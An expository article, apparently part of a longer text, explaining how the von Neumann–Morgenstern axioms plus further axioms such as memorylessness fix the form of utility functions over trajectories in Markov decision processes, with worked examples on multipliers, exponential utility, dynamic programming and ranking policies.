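# How rationality axioms determine the form of utility functions over sequences of decisions

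## Lotteries, utilities and sequences of decisions

Expected utility theory is the branch of decision theory that deals with uncertain outcomes. An agent, such as a person or a machine, assigns each possible outcome a number called a utility and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738 to explain why people will not pay large sums to enter a game of chance with an infinite expected payoff. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, called axioms, ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function.

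Their theorem applies to outcomes of any kind, so it does not determine how the utility of a complicated outcome depends on its parts. This matters when the outcome is a sequence of situations and actions, such as a journey or a robot's working day. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, usually take the value of such a sequence to be the sum of the rewards at each step. The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern (the VNM axioms) do not require this. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) identifies an additional axiom that does, along with weaker and stronger ones that lead to other formulas.

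### Preferences over lotteries

An agent's preferences are a relation between pairs of outcomes. The notation x ≿ y means that the agent likes x at least as much as y, x ≻ y means that it strictly prefers x, and x ≈ y means that it is indifferent. This ranking determines choices between certain outcomes but little else. If x ≻ y ≻ z, for example, the ranking does not determine whether y for sure is better than an even chance of x or z, because it does not show how much better x is than y.

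The remedy is to start from preferences between lotteries. Here, a lottery is a probability distribution over a finite number of outcomes. The expression ½x + ⅓y + ⅙z stands for a half chance of x, a one-third chance of y and a one-sixth chance of z. The plus signs only list the outcomes, which need not be quantities that can be added. A guaranteed outcome is a lottery that assigns it probability 1.

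A lottery is compound if one of its prizes is itself a lottery. Let M = ½x + ½z. Then ½x + ⅓y + ⅙M yields x with probability 7/12, y with probability 4/12 and z with probability 1/12. Economists usually assume that the agent treats this two-stage lottery and the one-stage lottery with those probabilities as the same, though some have built theories of choice without this assumption.

### The four axioms

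Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries: for all L and M, L ≿ M or M ≿ L, or both. A shopper who is equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this condition, because indifference is a judgment, but a shopper with no view about how the two compare violates it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) draw this distinction in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and suggest that people may be unable to compare virtues such as justice and mercy.

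Transitivity rules out cycles by requiring that if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N. For example, someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, must like tea at least as much as juice.

Continuity requires that whenever L ≿ M ≿ N, there is some probability p, possibly 0 or 1, at which the agent is indifferent between M and the mixture pL + (1−p)N. For example, a commuter might prefer the express to the slow train, and the slow train to being stranded. She can take the slow train for certain or gamble between catching the express and being stranded. She gambles if the risk of being stranded is tiny and refuses if it is large. Continuity implies that she is indifferent at some risk in between. An agent violates the axiom if she considers some outcome so bad that she would never accept any chance of it, however small.

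Independence is the condition that a part common to two lotteries makes no difference to their comparison. For all lotteries L, M and N, and every p greater than 0 and at most 1,

L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)N.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate the independence axiom with two coins that have the same probability of landing heads. The first gives an apple on heads and the second a banana, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the first coin, whatever that probability is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh explain why by supposing that the toss has already happened but the result is hidden. If the coin landed tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it landed heads, the choice is between an apple and a banana.

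The restriction to p greater than 0 is essential. At p = 0 both mixtures are just N, and N ≿ N holds trivially, so the "if and only if" would give both L ≿ M and M ≿ L for every pair of lotteries, making the agent indifferent between all of them. The 2022 paper's wording allows the same case at p = 1, because it puts the weight p on N and lets p run from 0 to 1 inclusive. This must be a slip, since the paper later discusses agents with strict preferences. Other statements of the axiom avoid it. Bowling and colleagues exclude both endpoints, while *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) exclude only the weight that removes L and M from the mixtures.

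Independence justifies two steps that recur in later proofs, cancellation and substitution. Cancellation means that if two lotteries contain the same part with the same probability, and that probability is less than 1, deleting the part from both does not change how they compare. Substitution means that replacing a prize in a compound lottery with one the agent finds equally good produces a lottery exactly as good as the original.

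### The theorem, and what it leaves free

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is an equivalence. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a real number to each lottery, such that L ≿ M exactly when u(L) ≥ u(M), and such that the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes:

u(p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

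A function with this second property is called a linear utility function. The usual proof constructs one from break-even probabilities.

Suppose an agent ranks four prizes: a month abroad (A), a week at the coast (B), a concert ticket (C) and nothing (D), with A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D. Let u(A) = 1 and u(D) = 0. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and D otherwise. Suppose we question the agent and find that p is 0.8. Then B ≈ 0.8A + 0.2D, and u(B) = 0.8. If the corresponding probability for C is 0.3, then u(C) = 0.3.

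If the agent must choose between the concert ticket and an even chance of the week at the coast or nothing, the gamble has an expected utility of ½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 = 0.4, against 0.3 for the ticket, so the agent should gamble. The axioms give the same answer without using utilities. Substitution turns the gamble, ½B + ½D, into ½(0.8A + 0.2D) + ½D, which reduces to 0.4A + 0.6D. The ticket is as good as 0.3A + 0.7D. Independence implies that, of two gambles between A and D, the one with the higher chance of A is better. Transitivity then implies that the original gamble is better than the ticket.

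The values 1 and 0 for the best and worst prizes were arbitrary. With 50 and −10 instead, the same break-even probabilities give 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × (−10) = 38 for the week at the coast and 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × (−10) = 8 for the ticket. Every new value is 60 times the old one, minus 10. The gamble now has an expected utility of 14, still above the ticket's 8.

In general, the utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation. If u represents the preferences, then so does au + b for any constants a > 0 and b, and no other linear utility function does. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degree sizes, but a temperature rise that is twice another in Celsius is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. In the example, the step from B up to A is 0.4 times the step from C up to B on either utility scale.

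A transformation that preserves only the order of the prizes can change how a prize ranks against a lottery. On the original scale, the week at the coast has utility 0.8 and ranks below the lottery 0.85A + 0.15D, which has expected utility 0.85. Taking the square root of each utility between 0 and 1 keeps the four prizes in the same order but raises the week at the coast to about 0.89. It then ranks above the lottery, whose expected utility is still 0.85.

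The reason for the uniqueness is short, and Bowling and colleagues spell it out in an appendix. Let u and v be two linear utility functions for the same preferences, and let x* and x₀ be a best and a worst outcome, with x* ≻ x₀. Every outcome x has a break-even probability c, at which x ≈ cx* + (1−c)x₀. That probability is a fact about the agent's preferences, so it is the same whichever function one uses:

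u(x) = c·u(x*) + (1−c)·u(x₀) and v(x) = c·v(x*) + (1−c)·v(x₀).

Solving the first equation for c and putting the result into the second gives v(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a = [v(x*) − v(x₀)] / [u(x*) − u(x₀)]. Both differences are positive, and so is a. (If there is no best or worst outcome, any two outcomes that the agent does not find equally good can serve as the reference points. If the agent is indifferent between everything, both functions are constant and any positive a will do.)

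Almost every result about sequences relies on the fact that if two linear utility functions represent the same ranking, one equals a times the other plus b, for some constants a > 0 and b. Suppose an axiom guarantees that some operation on lotteries preserves the agent's ranking of them. The utilities before and after the operation are then two linear utility functions for the same ranking, so they must be related in this way, and the constants a and b determine the form of the utility function.

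### From single outcomes to trajectories

The setting for sequences of decisions is a controlled Markov process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and each action allowed there, the probabilities of the possible next states. By the Markov property, these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A controlled Markov process is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, without rewards, because the aim is to derive the rewards from preferences.

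A transition, written t, is one step: a state s, the action a taken in it and the state s′ that follows. A trajectory, written τ, is a finite chain of transitions in which each starts where the previous one ended. If τ₁ ends in the state where τ₂ starts, then τ₁·τ₂ is the trajectory that runs through τ₁ and continues with τ₂. One can also put a trajectory in front of a lottery, provided that every trajectory in the lottery starts where the first one ends. The probabilities stay as they are and each prize gets the same beginning:

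τ·(pτ₁ + (1−p)τ₂) = p(τ·τ₁) + (1−p)(τ·τ₂).

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's actions. The most general policies can depend on the entire trajectory so far, while simpler ones depend only on the current state. Both kinds can be randomized.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take the finite trajectories of such a process as the outcomes, and lotteries over them as the objects of preference. The transition probabilities then affect the utility function only by determining which trajectories are possible. The restriction to finite trajectories is partly technical, because there are uncountably many infinite ones and the 2022 paper would need an additional axiom to cover them.

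Completeness is a stronger requirement here than it was with fruit, because the agent must compare trajectories that begin in different states. Pitis remarks of a closely related setting, however, that an agent inside the process only ever chooses between futures that begin in the same state.

Each state has an empty trajectory, which starts and ends there without a step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh treat all of these as a single object, ε, and set u(ε) = 0. Because utilities are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, we can always set the utility of one chosen outcome to zero. Setting it to zero for every state's empty trajectory also assumes that the agent finds these trajectories equally good, which excludes an agent who would simply rather be in one state than in another. With the zero fixed, we can still multiply all utilities by the same positive number, but make no other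 change.

### A running example

One small process will serve to compare the axioms. It comes from the 2022 paper. The agent starts in state s0, goes by way of either s1 or ŝ1 to s2, and from there moves to either s3 or ŝ3. The names of the actions do not matter, so a list of the states visited is enough to identify a trajectory. The hats mark the options that the agent likes at least as much when each stage stands alone:

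- ⟨s0, ŝ1, s2⟩ ≿ ⟨s0, s1, s2⟩
- ⟨s2, ŝ3⟩ ≿ ⟨s2, s3⟩

For example, let s0 be home and s2 the town square. The agent can get to the square through a park (ŝ1) or past a bakery (s1), and from there can go on to a restaurant (ŝ3) or a museum (s3). The agent enjoys the park more than the bakery and, starting from the square, prefers the restaurant to the museum.

The VNM axioms do not imply that the agent will want to go to the restaurant on arriving at the square. They allow an agent to prefer the restaurant after walking through the park, but the museum after stopping at the bakery for a pie. The following utilities describe such an agent.

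| Trajectory | Utility |
|---|---|
| ⟨s0, ŝ1, s2⟩ | 4 |
| ⟨s0, s1, s2⟩ | 2 |
| ⟨s2, ŝ3⟩ | 5 |
| ⟨s2, s3⟩ | 1 |
| ⟨s0, ŝ1, s2, ŝ3⟩ | 10 |
| ⟨s0, ŝ1, s2, s3⟩ | 6 |
| ⟨s0, s1, s2, ŝ3⟩ | 3 |
| ⟨s0, s1, s2, s3⟩ | 7 |

These numbers are made up. Ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, whatever the utilities of the trajectories are.

This agent does worse if it bases its choice only on the current state. Suppose that roadworks determine the route, so that the agent passes through the park or past the bakery with equal probability. If it chooses the restaurant after the park and the museum after the bakery, its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 = 8.5. Always choosing the restaurant gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 3 = 6.5, and always choosing the museum gives ½ × 6 + ½ × 7 = 6.5. Tossing a coin at the square to choose between them also gives 6.5.

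The other problem is the number of utilities to specify. The process has six possible transitions but sixteen non-empty trajectories, and the axioms allow sixteen unrelated utilities, even for trajectories that overlap almost entirely. Ten copies of the first stage in sequence have 40 transitions but 1,024 routes from start to finish. Nobody could write down preferences one trajectory at a time for a process of realistic size, and a learning program could infer nothing about one route from its experience of another. Reducing the number of independent utilities requires an axiom that relates the utilities of overlapping trajectories.

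### The reward hypothesis and the axioms to come

Recent interest in such axioms stems from the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues trace it to Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, who stated it on a web page in 2004 and again in the 2018 edition of his textbook with Andrew Barto. He wrote that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". This scalar signal is the reward, a single number at each step.

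Whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define a goal as a preference relation over lotteries of trajectories that satisfies the VNM axioms. This definition is demanding because the relation must rank every pair of possible behaviors, not just identify the best one. Bowling and colleagues also start from preferences, but over sequences of observations and actions, so a goal can be stated without reference to a particular environment. If goals are preferences, the question is which preferences a sum of rewards can represent.

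The table lists the main axioms that these authors add to the VNM axioms and the resulting form of utility. Memorylessness, additivity and path-obliviousness come from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, and temporal γ-indifference comes from Bowling and colleagues. Dynamic consistency is the main axiom added by Pitis, who ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy, while the others rank trajectories or histories. The last row, which lacks continuity, comes from Shakerinava and colleagues. In the formulas, r(t) is the reward for a transition, m(t) and γ(t) multiply everything after it, and φ is a function that gives each state a value.

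| Axioms | Content of the addition | Form of utility |
|---|---|---|
| VNM axioms alone | None | One unrelated number per trajectory |
| VNM and memorylessness | Putting the same past in front of two futures never changes which the agent prefers | u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0 |
| VNM, dynamic consistency and related conditions | The agent ranks plans for the next step onward the same way before and after taking an action | A reward and a multiplier for each state and action |
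| VNM and temporal γ-indifference | A transition in front of two futures scales the difference in their utility by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 | u(t·τ) = r(t) + γ(t)u(τ); a discounted sum if γ is the same constant below 1 everywhere |
| VNM and additivity | Exchanging one past for another never changes a comparison, even inside a larger lottery | u(τ) = the sum of r(t) over the steps of τ |
| VNM and path-obliviousness | Only the first and last states of a trajectory matter | u(τ) = φ(last state) − φ(first state) |
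| VNM without continuity, and memorylessness | As for memorylessness, except that some events may end all influence of what follows | Rewards are lists of numbers in order of priority, and multipliers are matrices |

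## Memoryless preferences give a reward and a multiplier at each step

An agent that wants the restaurant after the park but the museum after the bakery has to remember which way it came. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule out such preferences with the axiom of memorylessness. For every state s, every trajectory τ that ends in s, and all lotteries L and M over trajectories that start in s,

τ·L ≿ τ·M if and only if L ≿ M.

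If the agent prefers the restaurant to the museum when it starts at the square, it must also prefer the restaurant after the park and after the bakery. The axiom does not restrict how the agent compares the two routes.

Memorylessness applies to gambles as well as certain futures. Suppose an agent cares only about the money it earns along a trajectory, and its utility is the square root of the total. Its preferences between certain futures are memoryless, because it prefers more money to less whatever it has already earned. But its preferences between gambles depend on its earlier earnings. If it has earned nothing, it prefers a certain 36 dollars, which has utility 6, to an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, which has expected utility ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If it has already earned 300 dollars, it prefers the gamble, because the certain payment would bring its utility to √336 ≈ 18.33, while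 the gamble has expected utility ½√400 + ½√300 ≈ 18.66. This reversal violates the axiom.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries of finite trajectories satisfy the VNM axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that they are also memoryless if and only if each transition t has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) such that the function defined by

u(ε) = 0 and u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ)

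is a linear utility function for those preferences. A controlled Markov process with these two numbers on each transition is an affine-reward process. Pitis had already derived the same recursion from preferences over policies.

The proof begins with the utility function u from the VNM theorem, with u(ε) = 0. For any transition t that ends in state s′, each lottery L over trajectories starting in s′ has utility u(L) on its own and utility v(L) = u(t·L) when t comes before it.

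The function v is linear, like u. Putting t in front of a mixture puts it in front of each part, so

v(pL + (1−p)M) = u(p(t·L) + (1−p)(t·M)) = p·v(L) + (1−p)·v(M).

The two functions also represent the same ranking. By definition, v(L) ≥ v(M) exactly when t·L ≿ t·M. Memorylessness makes this equivalent to L ≿ M, which holds exactly when u(L) ≥ u(M). But two linear utility functions for the same ranking can differ only by a positive affine transformation. There must therefore be constants m(t) > 0 and r(t) such that

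u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L)

for every lottery L that starts in s′. Applied to a single trajectory, this is the formula in the theorem. The same argument works for every other transition.

Conversely, if the formula holds, putting a trajectory in front of a lottery multiplies the lottery's utility by a positive number and adds a constant. This does not change which of two lotteries has the higher utility, so the preferences are memoryless.

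Setting L = ε gives u(t) = r(t), so the reward is the utility of making the transition and then stopping. To interpret the multiplier, put t in front of two different futures and subtract:

u(t·τ₁) − u(t·τ₂) = m(t)[u(τ₁) − u(τ₂)].

The multiplier is how much t scales the differences in utility between futures. The axiom rules out a negative multiplier, which would reverse the agent's ranking of futures, and a multiplier of zero, which would make the agent indifferent between them. Shakerinava and colleagues later relaxed the axiom to allow zero.

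### How far preferences fix the two numbers

Rescaling all utilities by a positive constant multiplies every reward by that constant and leaves the multipliers the same. The rewards are therefore unique up to positive scaling, and the multipliers are unique except when every continuation after t is exactly as good as stopping. In that case, m(t) only multiplies zero, so it can be any positive number. In the running example, this is true of the steps into the restaurant and the museum, where the process ends.

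Because the multiplier does not depend on the scale, we can measure it directly from choices. Take two futures that start in s′, with τ₁ ≻ τ₂, and offer the agent these gambles:

- t·τ₁ with probability p, and otherwise τ₂
- t·τ₂ with probability p, and otherwise τ₁

The agent chooses whether to have the better future after t or without t. Compared with the second gamble, the first gives the agent m(t)[u(τ₁) − u(τ₂)] more utility with probability p and u(τ₁) − u(τ₂) less with probability 1 − p. The agent is indifferent when p·m(t) = 1 − p, so m(t) = (1−p)/p. An agent indifferent at p = ½ has a multiplier of 1, and one indifferent at p = 1/6 has a multiplier of 5.

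Applying the recursion repeatedly turns it into a weighted sum. For three transitions,

u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + m(t₁)r(t₂) + m(t₁)m(t₂)r(t₃),

and in general

u(t₁·…·tₙ) = Σₖ [m(t₁) × … × m(tₖ₋₁)] r(tₖ),

where the product in front of the first reward is 1. Each reward counts in proportion to the product of the multipliers before it. If every multiplier is the same number γ, the weights are 1, γ, γ² and so on, and if every multiplier is 1, utility is a plain sum.

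A whole trajectory acts on the future just as a single transition does:

u(τ·τ′) = u(τ) + m(τ)u(τ′),

where m(τ) is the product of the multipliers along τ. However long the past is, this one number captures its entire effect on the value of what follows.

The formula also requires fewer numbers. The running example takes at most 12, two for each transition, instead of 16. Ten copies of its first stage take 80, whereas the complete routes alone would take 1,024 without the formula.

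### The running example with multipliers

We can apply the formula to the walk into town by treating each route to the square as a single block with its own reward and multiplier. Suppose the walk through the park is pleasant but tiring, so the agent gets half as much out of whatever comes next. At the bakery it meets friends who come along, and everything afterwards is five times as good.

| Part of the trip | Reward | Multiplier |
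|---|---|---|
| Park route, ⟨s0, ŝ1, s2⟩ | 3 | 0.5 |
| Bakery route, ⟨s0, s1, s2⟩ | 1 | 5 |
| Restaurant, ⟨s2, ŝ3⟩ | 4 | Arbitrary |
| Museum, ⟨s2, s3⟩ | 1 | Arbitrary |

The complete trips have the following utilities.

| Trip | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Park, restaurant | 3 + 0.5 × 4 | 5 |
| Park, museum | 3 + 0.5 × 1 | 3.5 |
| Bakery, restaurant | 1 + 5 × 4 | 21 |
| Bakery, museum | 1 + 5 × 1 | 6 |

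The restaurant is better than the museum after either route, as memorylessness requires, but the size of its advantage depends on the route. The advantage is 3 for an agent that starts at the square, 1.5 after the park and 15 after the bakery.

On their own, the park is better than the bakery and the restaurant is better than the museum. Yet the trip that combines the two worse parts has utility 6, and the one that combines the two better parts has utility 5. Memorylessness permits this because it only constrains comparisons between futures that follow the same past.

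An agent that chose its route by the reward alone would take the park and end up with 5. To choose well, it has to work backward. The best it can do from the square is 4, so the park route is worth 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 and the bakery route is worth 1 + 5 × 4 = 21. If roadworks force it onto one route or the other with equal probability, always going to the restaurant gives ½ × 5 + ½ × 21 = 13, and remembering the route would not improve on that.

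### Preferences that depend only on total payoff

The square-root agent violated memorylessness, which raises the question of which functions of total earnings satisfy it. Suppose that each transition brings a payoff, such as a sum of money, and that u(τ) = f(total payoff along τ). (Much of the literature calls these payoffs rewards, but here r(t) already has that name.) Let f be continuous and increasing, with f(0) = 0, and suppose that payoffs of any two sizes x and y can follow each other in either order. If x comes first, the theorem gives

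f(x + y) = f(x) + m(x)f(y).

If y comes first, the total is the same, so f(x + y) = f(y) + m(y)f(x). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives, for nonzero x and y,

[1 − m(x)] / f(x) = [1 − m(y)] / f(y).

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so both equal some constant k. Therefore m(x) = 1 − k·f(x).

If k = 0, every multiplier is 1 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions with this property are the linear ones, f(x) = ax.

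If k is not zero, we can substitute the formula for f(x + y) into m(x + y) = 1 − k·f(x + y):

m(x + y) = 1 − k·f(x) − m(x)·k·f(y) = m(x) − m(x)[1 − m(y)] = m(x)m(y).

A continuous positive function that turns sums into products is an exponential, so m(x) = exp(−λx) for some λ. After rescaling, the utility function is

f(x) = [1 − exp(−λx)] / λ.

The utility function must therefore be linear or exponential. When λ is positive, the agent is risk-averse, and each gain reduces the weight of everything after it. When λ is negative, the agent is risk-seeking.

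Suppose earning 10 dollars halves the value of everything after it, so that exp(−λx) = 2^(−x/10). The certain equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that the agent finds equally good. For an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing, it is about 6.78 dollars. If the agent has already earned 10 dollars, the possible totals are 30 and 10 dollars, and their certain equivalent is about 16.78 dollars. Subtracting the 10 dollars already earned leaves 6.78 again, so the agent's earlier winnings do not change the guaranteed amount it would accept instead of a gamble.

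Multipliers also let an agent care about how risks at different times are related. Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in their textbook *Dynamic Programming*, describe a worker choosing between a daily wage set for life by one coin toss and a wage set by a new toss each day. If lifetime utility is a discounted sum of daily utilities, the worker must be indifferent, because the chances on any given day are the same under both offers. Our exponential agent prefers separate tosses. Over two days with a wage of 10 dollars or nothing, and with utility 1 − 2^(−x/10) for total earnings x, a single toss gives an expected utility of ½ × 0.75 = 0.375, while separate tosses give ½ × 0.5 + ¼ × 0.75 = 0.4375.

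Affine-reward processes are more general than exponential utility. Under exponential utility, a payoff's reward r and multiplier m satisfy r = (1 − m)/λ, with the same λ for every payoff, so the reward determines the multiplier. The running example doesn't fit this formula, because the park route, with reward 3 and multiplier 0.5, requires λ = 1/6, while the bakery route, with reward 1 and multiplier 5, requires λ = −4.

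### Which objectives dynamic programming can optimize

Working backward from the end, as the agent did from the square, is the idea behind dynamic programming. The method computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, applied it to decision makers with constant risk sensitivity, whose utility is exponential in the total payoff. They maximized the certain equivalent of that total. If V(s) is the best certain equivalent available from state s, and V(s′) is the corresponding value with one step fewer to go, the recursion is

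V(s) = maxₐ −(1/λ) ln Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(−λ[x(s, a, s′) + V(s′)]),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ and x(s, a, s′) is the payoff on the way. Past earnings do not appear. Howard and Matheson also gave a procedure for processes without an end, which finds the fixed rule with the highest certain equivalent gain.

No other continuous objective works in this way. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) studied undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps and asked which properties of the total payoff can be optimized exactly by dynamic programming. Their idealized algorithm stores the whole probability distribution of future payoffs at every state. It picks the action whose distribution scores best on the objective, then passes that distribution back to the previous step.

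The square-root agent shows how this can fail. Suppose the first step pays 300 dollars and the second offers the same choice as before between the sure 36 dollars and the gamble. The algorithm evaluates the last step first, without the 300 dollars, and picks the sure payment, but the gamble is better for the trip as a whole. Storing the full distribution of future payoffs does not help, because the better choice depends on what the agent has already received.

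Marthe and colleagues use small processes of this kind to prove that any objective the algorithm always optimizes must satisfy a version of the independence axiom, and that adding the same amount to every outcome must never reverse a strict preference. The second condition is essentially memorylessness applied to payoffs. They then show that a continuous objective satisfying both conditions must rank distributions of total payoff by their mean or by an exponential utility. To prove this, they take a sure amount that is as good as an even chance of 0 or h, add x to all the outcomes, and differentiate the resulting equation twice. This gives f″ = βf′ for some constant β, whose nonconstant solutions are linear or exponential.

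The restriction applies to finding the best policy. For a given policy, dynamic programming can compute many other properties of the total, including its variance. One can also optimize other objectives by adding the running total to the state, so that an agent at the square with 300 dollars is in a different state from one with nothing. This makes the set of states much larger. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) combines this technique with storing whole distributions, and proves that the resulting method can optimize any expected utility over a finite number of undiscounted steps.

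Discounting the payoffs before applying the exponential function destroys memorylessness. Suppose the agent for whom earning 10 dollars halves the value of what follows also counts payoffs one step away at half their size. It prefers 8 dollars now to an even chance of 20 dollars or nothing, because the sure payment has utility 1 − 2^(−0.8) ≈ 0.43 and the gamble has 0.375. If an uneventful step comes first, the 8 dollars count as 4 and the 20 as 10. The sure payment then has utility 1 − 2^(−0.4) ≈ 0.24 and the gamble has 0.25, so the agent prefers the gamble. The preference reverses because the delay makes the stakes smaller, and an exponential agent is closer to neutral about small risks.

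The best rule for such an agent can therefore change with time. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, combined exponential utility with time preference and showed that optimal policies exist but need not be stationary, meaning that they may use different rules at different steps. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) instead gives learning algorithms that find the best stationary policy.

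Economists often avoid the problem by discounting the certain equivalent of the future at each step instead of the payoffs. Sargent and Stachurski show that the resulting recursion has exactly one solution when the discount factor is below 1. However, the value then depends on when the agent learns the outcome. Suppose 20 dollars or nothing will arrive in two steps, with the same λ and a discount factor of ½. The prospect is worth about 2.08 if a coin flip decides the outcome during the first step and about 1.70 if it does so during the second. The payoffs, their dates and their probabilities are identical, so no expected utility over sequences of payoffs can give the two cases different values.

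### Why an optimal policy can ignore the past

Suppose that an agent with memoryless preferences has reached state s by way of trajectory τ. Its expected utility from here is

u(τ) + m(τ) × (the expected utility of the rest, counted from s).

The agent can no longer change u(τ) or m(τ), and m(τ) is positive, so it should maximize the expected utility of what follows. By the Markov property, the probabilities of future events depend on s and the agent's plan, not on τ. A plan that is best for an agent starting in s is therefore also best for one that arrives there by any route.

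Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh conclude that some optimal policy depends only on the current state. Because a policy may run forever, they define the utility of an infinite trajectory as the limit of the utility of its first T transitions as T grows. They assume that the resulting expected utility exists for every policy and every starting state. Their proof takes an optimal policy for each starting state and builds a new policy from the first actions of all these policies.

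The proof assumes that optimal policies exist, but they may not. Consider a state with two actions. Stopping gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. Waiting gives no reward, has a multiplier of 2 and leads back to the same state. An agent that waits n times and then stops gets 2ⁿ, so waiting once more before stopping is always better. An agent that waits forever gets 0, because every finite stretch of waiting has utility 0.

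Random choices complicate this example. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin before each action, waiting on tails and stopping on heads. It stops after n waits with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ and then gets utility 2ⁿ, so each n contributes ½ to the expected utility and the total is infinite. The example therefore violates the assumption that every policy has a value, unless infinite values are allowed, in which case tossing the coin is an optimal policy.

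A different process avoids this complication. Its states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Stopping in state k gives a reward of k/(k + 1), while waiting gives no reward and leads to state k + 1. All the multipliers are 1. Every policy, randomized or not, has a finite value below 1, but an agent can get as close to 1 as it likes by waiting long enough before it stops, so no policy is best.

Even when optimal policies exist, combining their first actions can produce a policy that is not optimal. In the earlier example with a single state and two actions, suppose the multiplier for waiting is 1 instead of 2. Stopping at once gives 1, and so does waiting once and then stopping, so both plans are optimal. If the proof's construction starts from the second plan, whose first action is to wait, the resulting policy waits every time the agent is in that state and has value 0. The proposition still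 holds here, since stopping at once is optimal and needs no memory, but the construction may not produce that policy.

Multipliers below 1 solve both problems when the process is finite. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that some policy without memory or randomization is then optimal from every starting state. If the largest multiplier is b, everything after the first n steps has a weight of at most bⁿ. This weight shrinks to zero as n grows, so a benefit loses its value if the agent keeps putting it off. An agent then behaves optimally if it always takes an action that is best when followed by optimal behavior.

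This condition is stricter than necessary. Economists study the same recursion as a form of discounting that varies with circumstances. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) shows that optimal policies exist under a weaker condition, but leaves open the case in which the agent's actions affect the discount factor. Sargent and Stachurski's textbook covers factors that depend on the state, the action and the next state. Roughly, the expected product of the multipliers must shrink toward zero under every policy, although individual multipliers may exceed 1. For example, if each step has a multiplier of 1.5 or 0.3 with equal probability, independently of the others, the expected product after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. The doubling example violates the condition because waiting n times gives a product of 2ⁿ. The bakery's multiplier of 5 is allowed because the agent can pass the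 bakery only once.

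## Ranking policies instead of trajectories

A trajectory records what happened, but not what else could have happened. Pitis argues that this makes preferences between trajectories ambiguous. Suppose a driver overtakes a truck on a blind bend, meets no oncoming traffic and gets home a minute early. The outcome is better than if she had stayed behind the truck, but overtaking was a worse decision because she risked a crash. Someone's preference between the two trips could therefore reverse depending on whether they judge the outcome or the decision.

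Judging the decision also requires knowing how likely an oncoming car was and what the driver would have done if she had met one, neither of which is in the trajectory. A driver who would have braked and pulled back in took a smaller risk than one who would have frozen, but on an empty road their trajectories are identical.

The trajectory approach can handle such risks as long as lotteries represent them. Suppose that getting home early has utility 1, staying behind the truck 0 and crashing −1,000, and that overtaking leads to a crash with probability 0.01. Overtaking then has expected utility 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, so the driver should stay behind the truck. But if someone judges a trip in which she overtakes safely by the decision behind it, and gives it utility −9.01 instead of 1, they count the danger of a crash twice, and the expected utility of overtaking falls to 0.99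 × (−9.01) + 0.01 × (−1,000) ≈ −18.92.

### Prospects

Pitis ranks prospects. A prospect (s, Π) is a starting state s together with a policy Π of any kind, and it represents everything that might happen if the agent starts in s and follows Π forever. Ranking policies alone would not be enough, because the ranking can depend on where the agent starts. For example, if a process has two unconnected parts, one policy may be better in the first part and another in the second. A process that ends fits this definition if its final state repeats forever.

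In a prospect, all the uncertainty is still unresolved, as in the temporal lotteries of the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus. The prospect of overtaking includes both crashing and avoiding a crash, and the policy determines what the driver would do in each case.

The ranking of prospects must not depend on the time or on what happened before the agent reached s. Pitis calls this assumption Markov preference and defends it in several ways. One can restrict the theory to time zero, when there is no earlier history. The usual objectives of reinforcement learning imply the assumption, and many learning programs could not violate it because their only input is the current state. One can also include any relevant history in the state.

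Lotteries over prospects also require comparisons between starting states, which the agent itself never has to make. To give these comparisons meaning, Pitis borrows the veil of ignorance, which John Harsanyi and John Rawls used to ask what society people would choose without knowing their own place in it. In his version, someone chooses between prospects before knowing where the agent will start. The designer of an artificial agent is in roughly this position, because they can set the agent's internal state but may not know which history it corresponds to.

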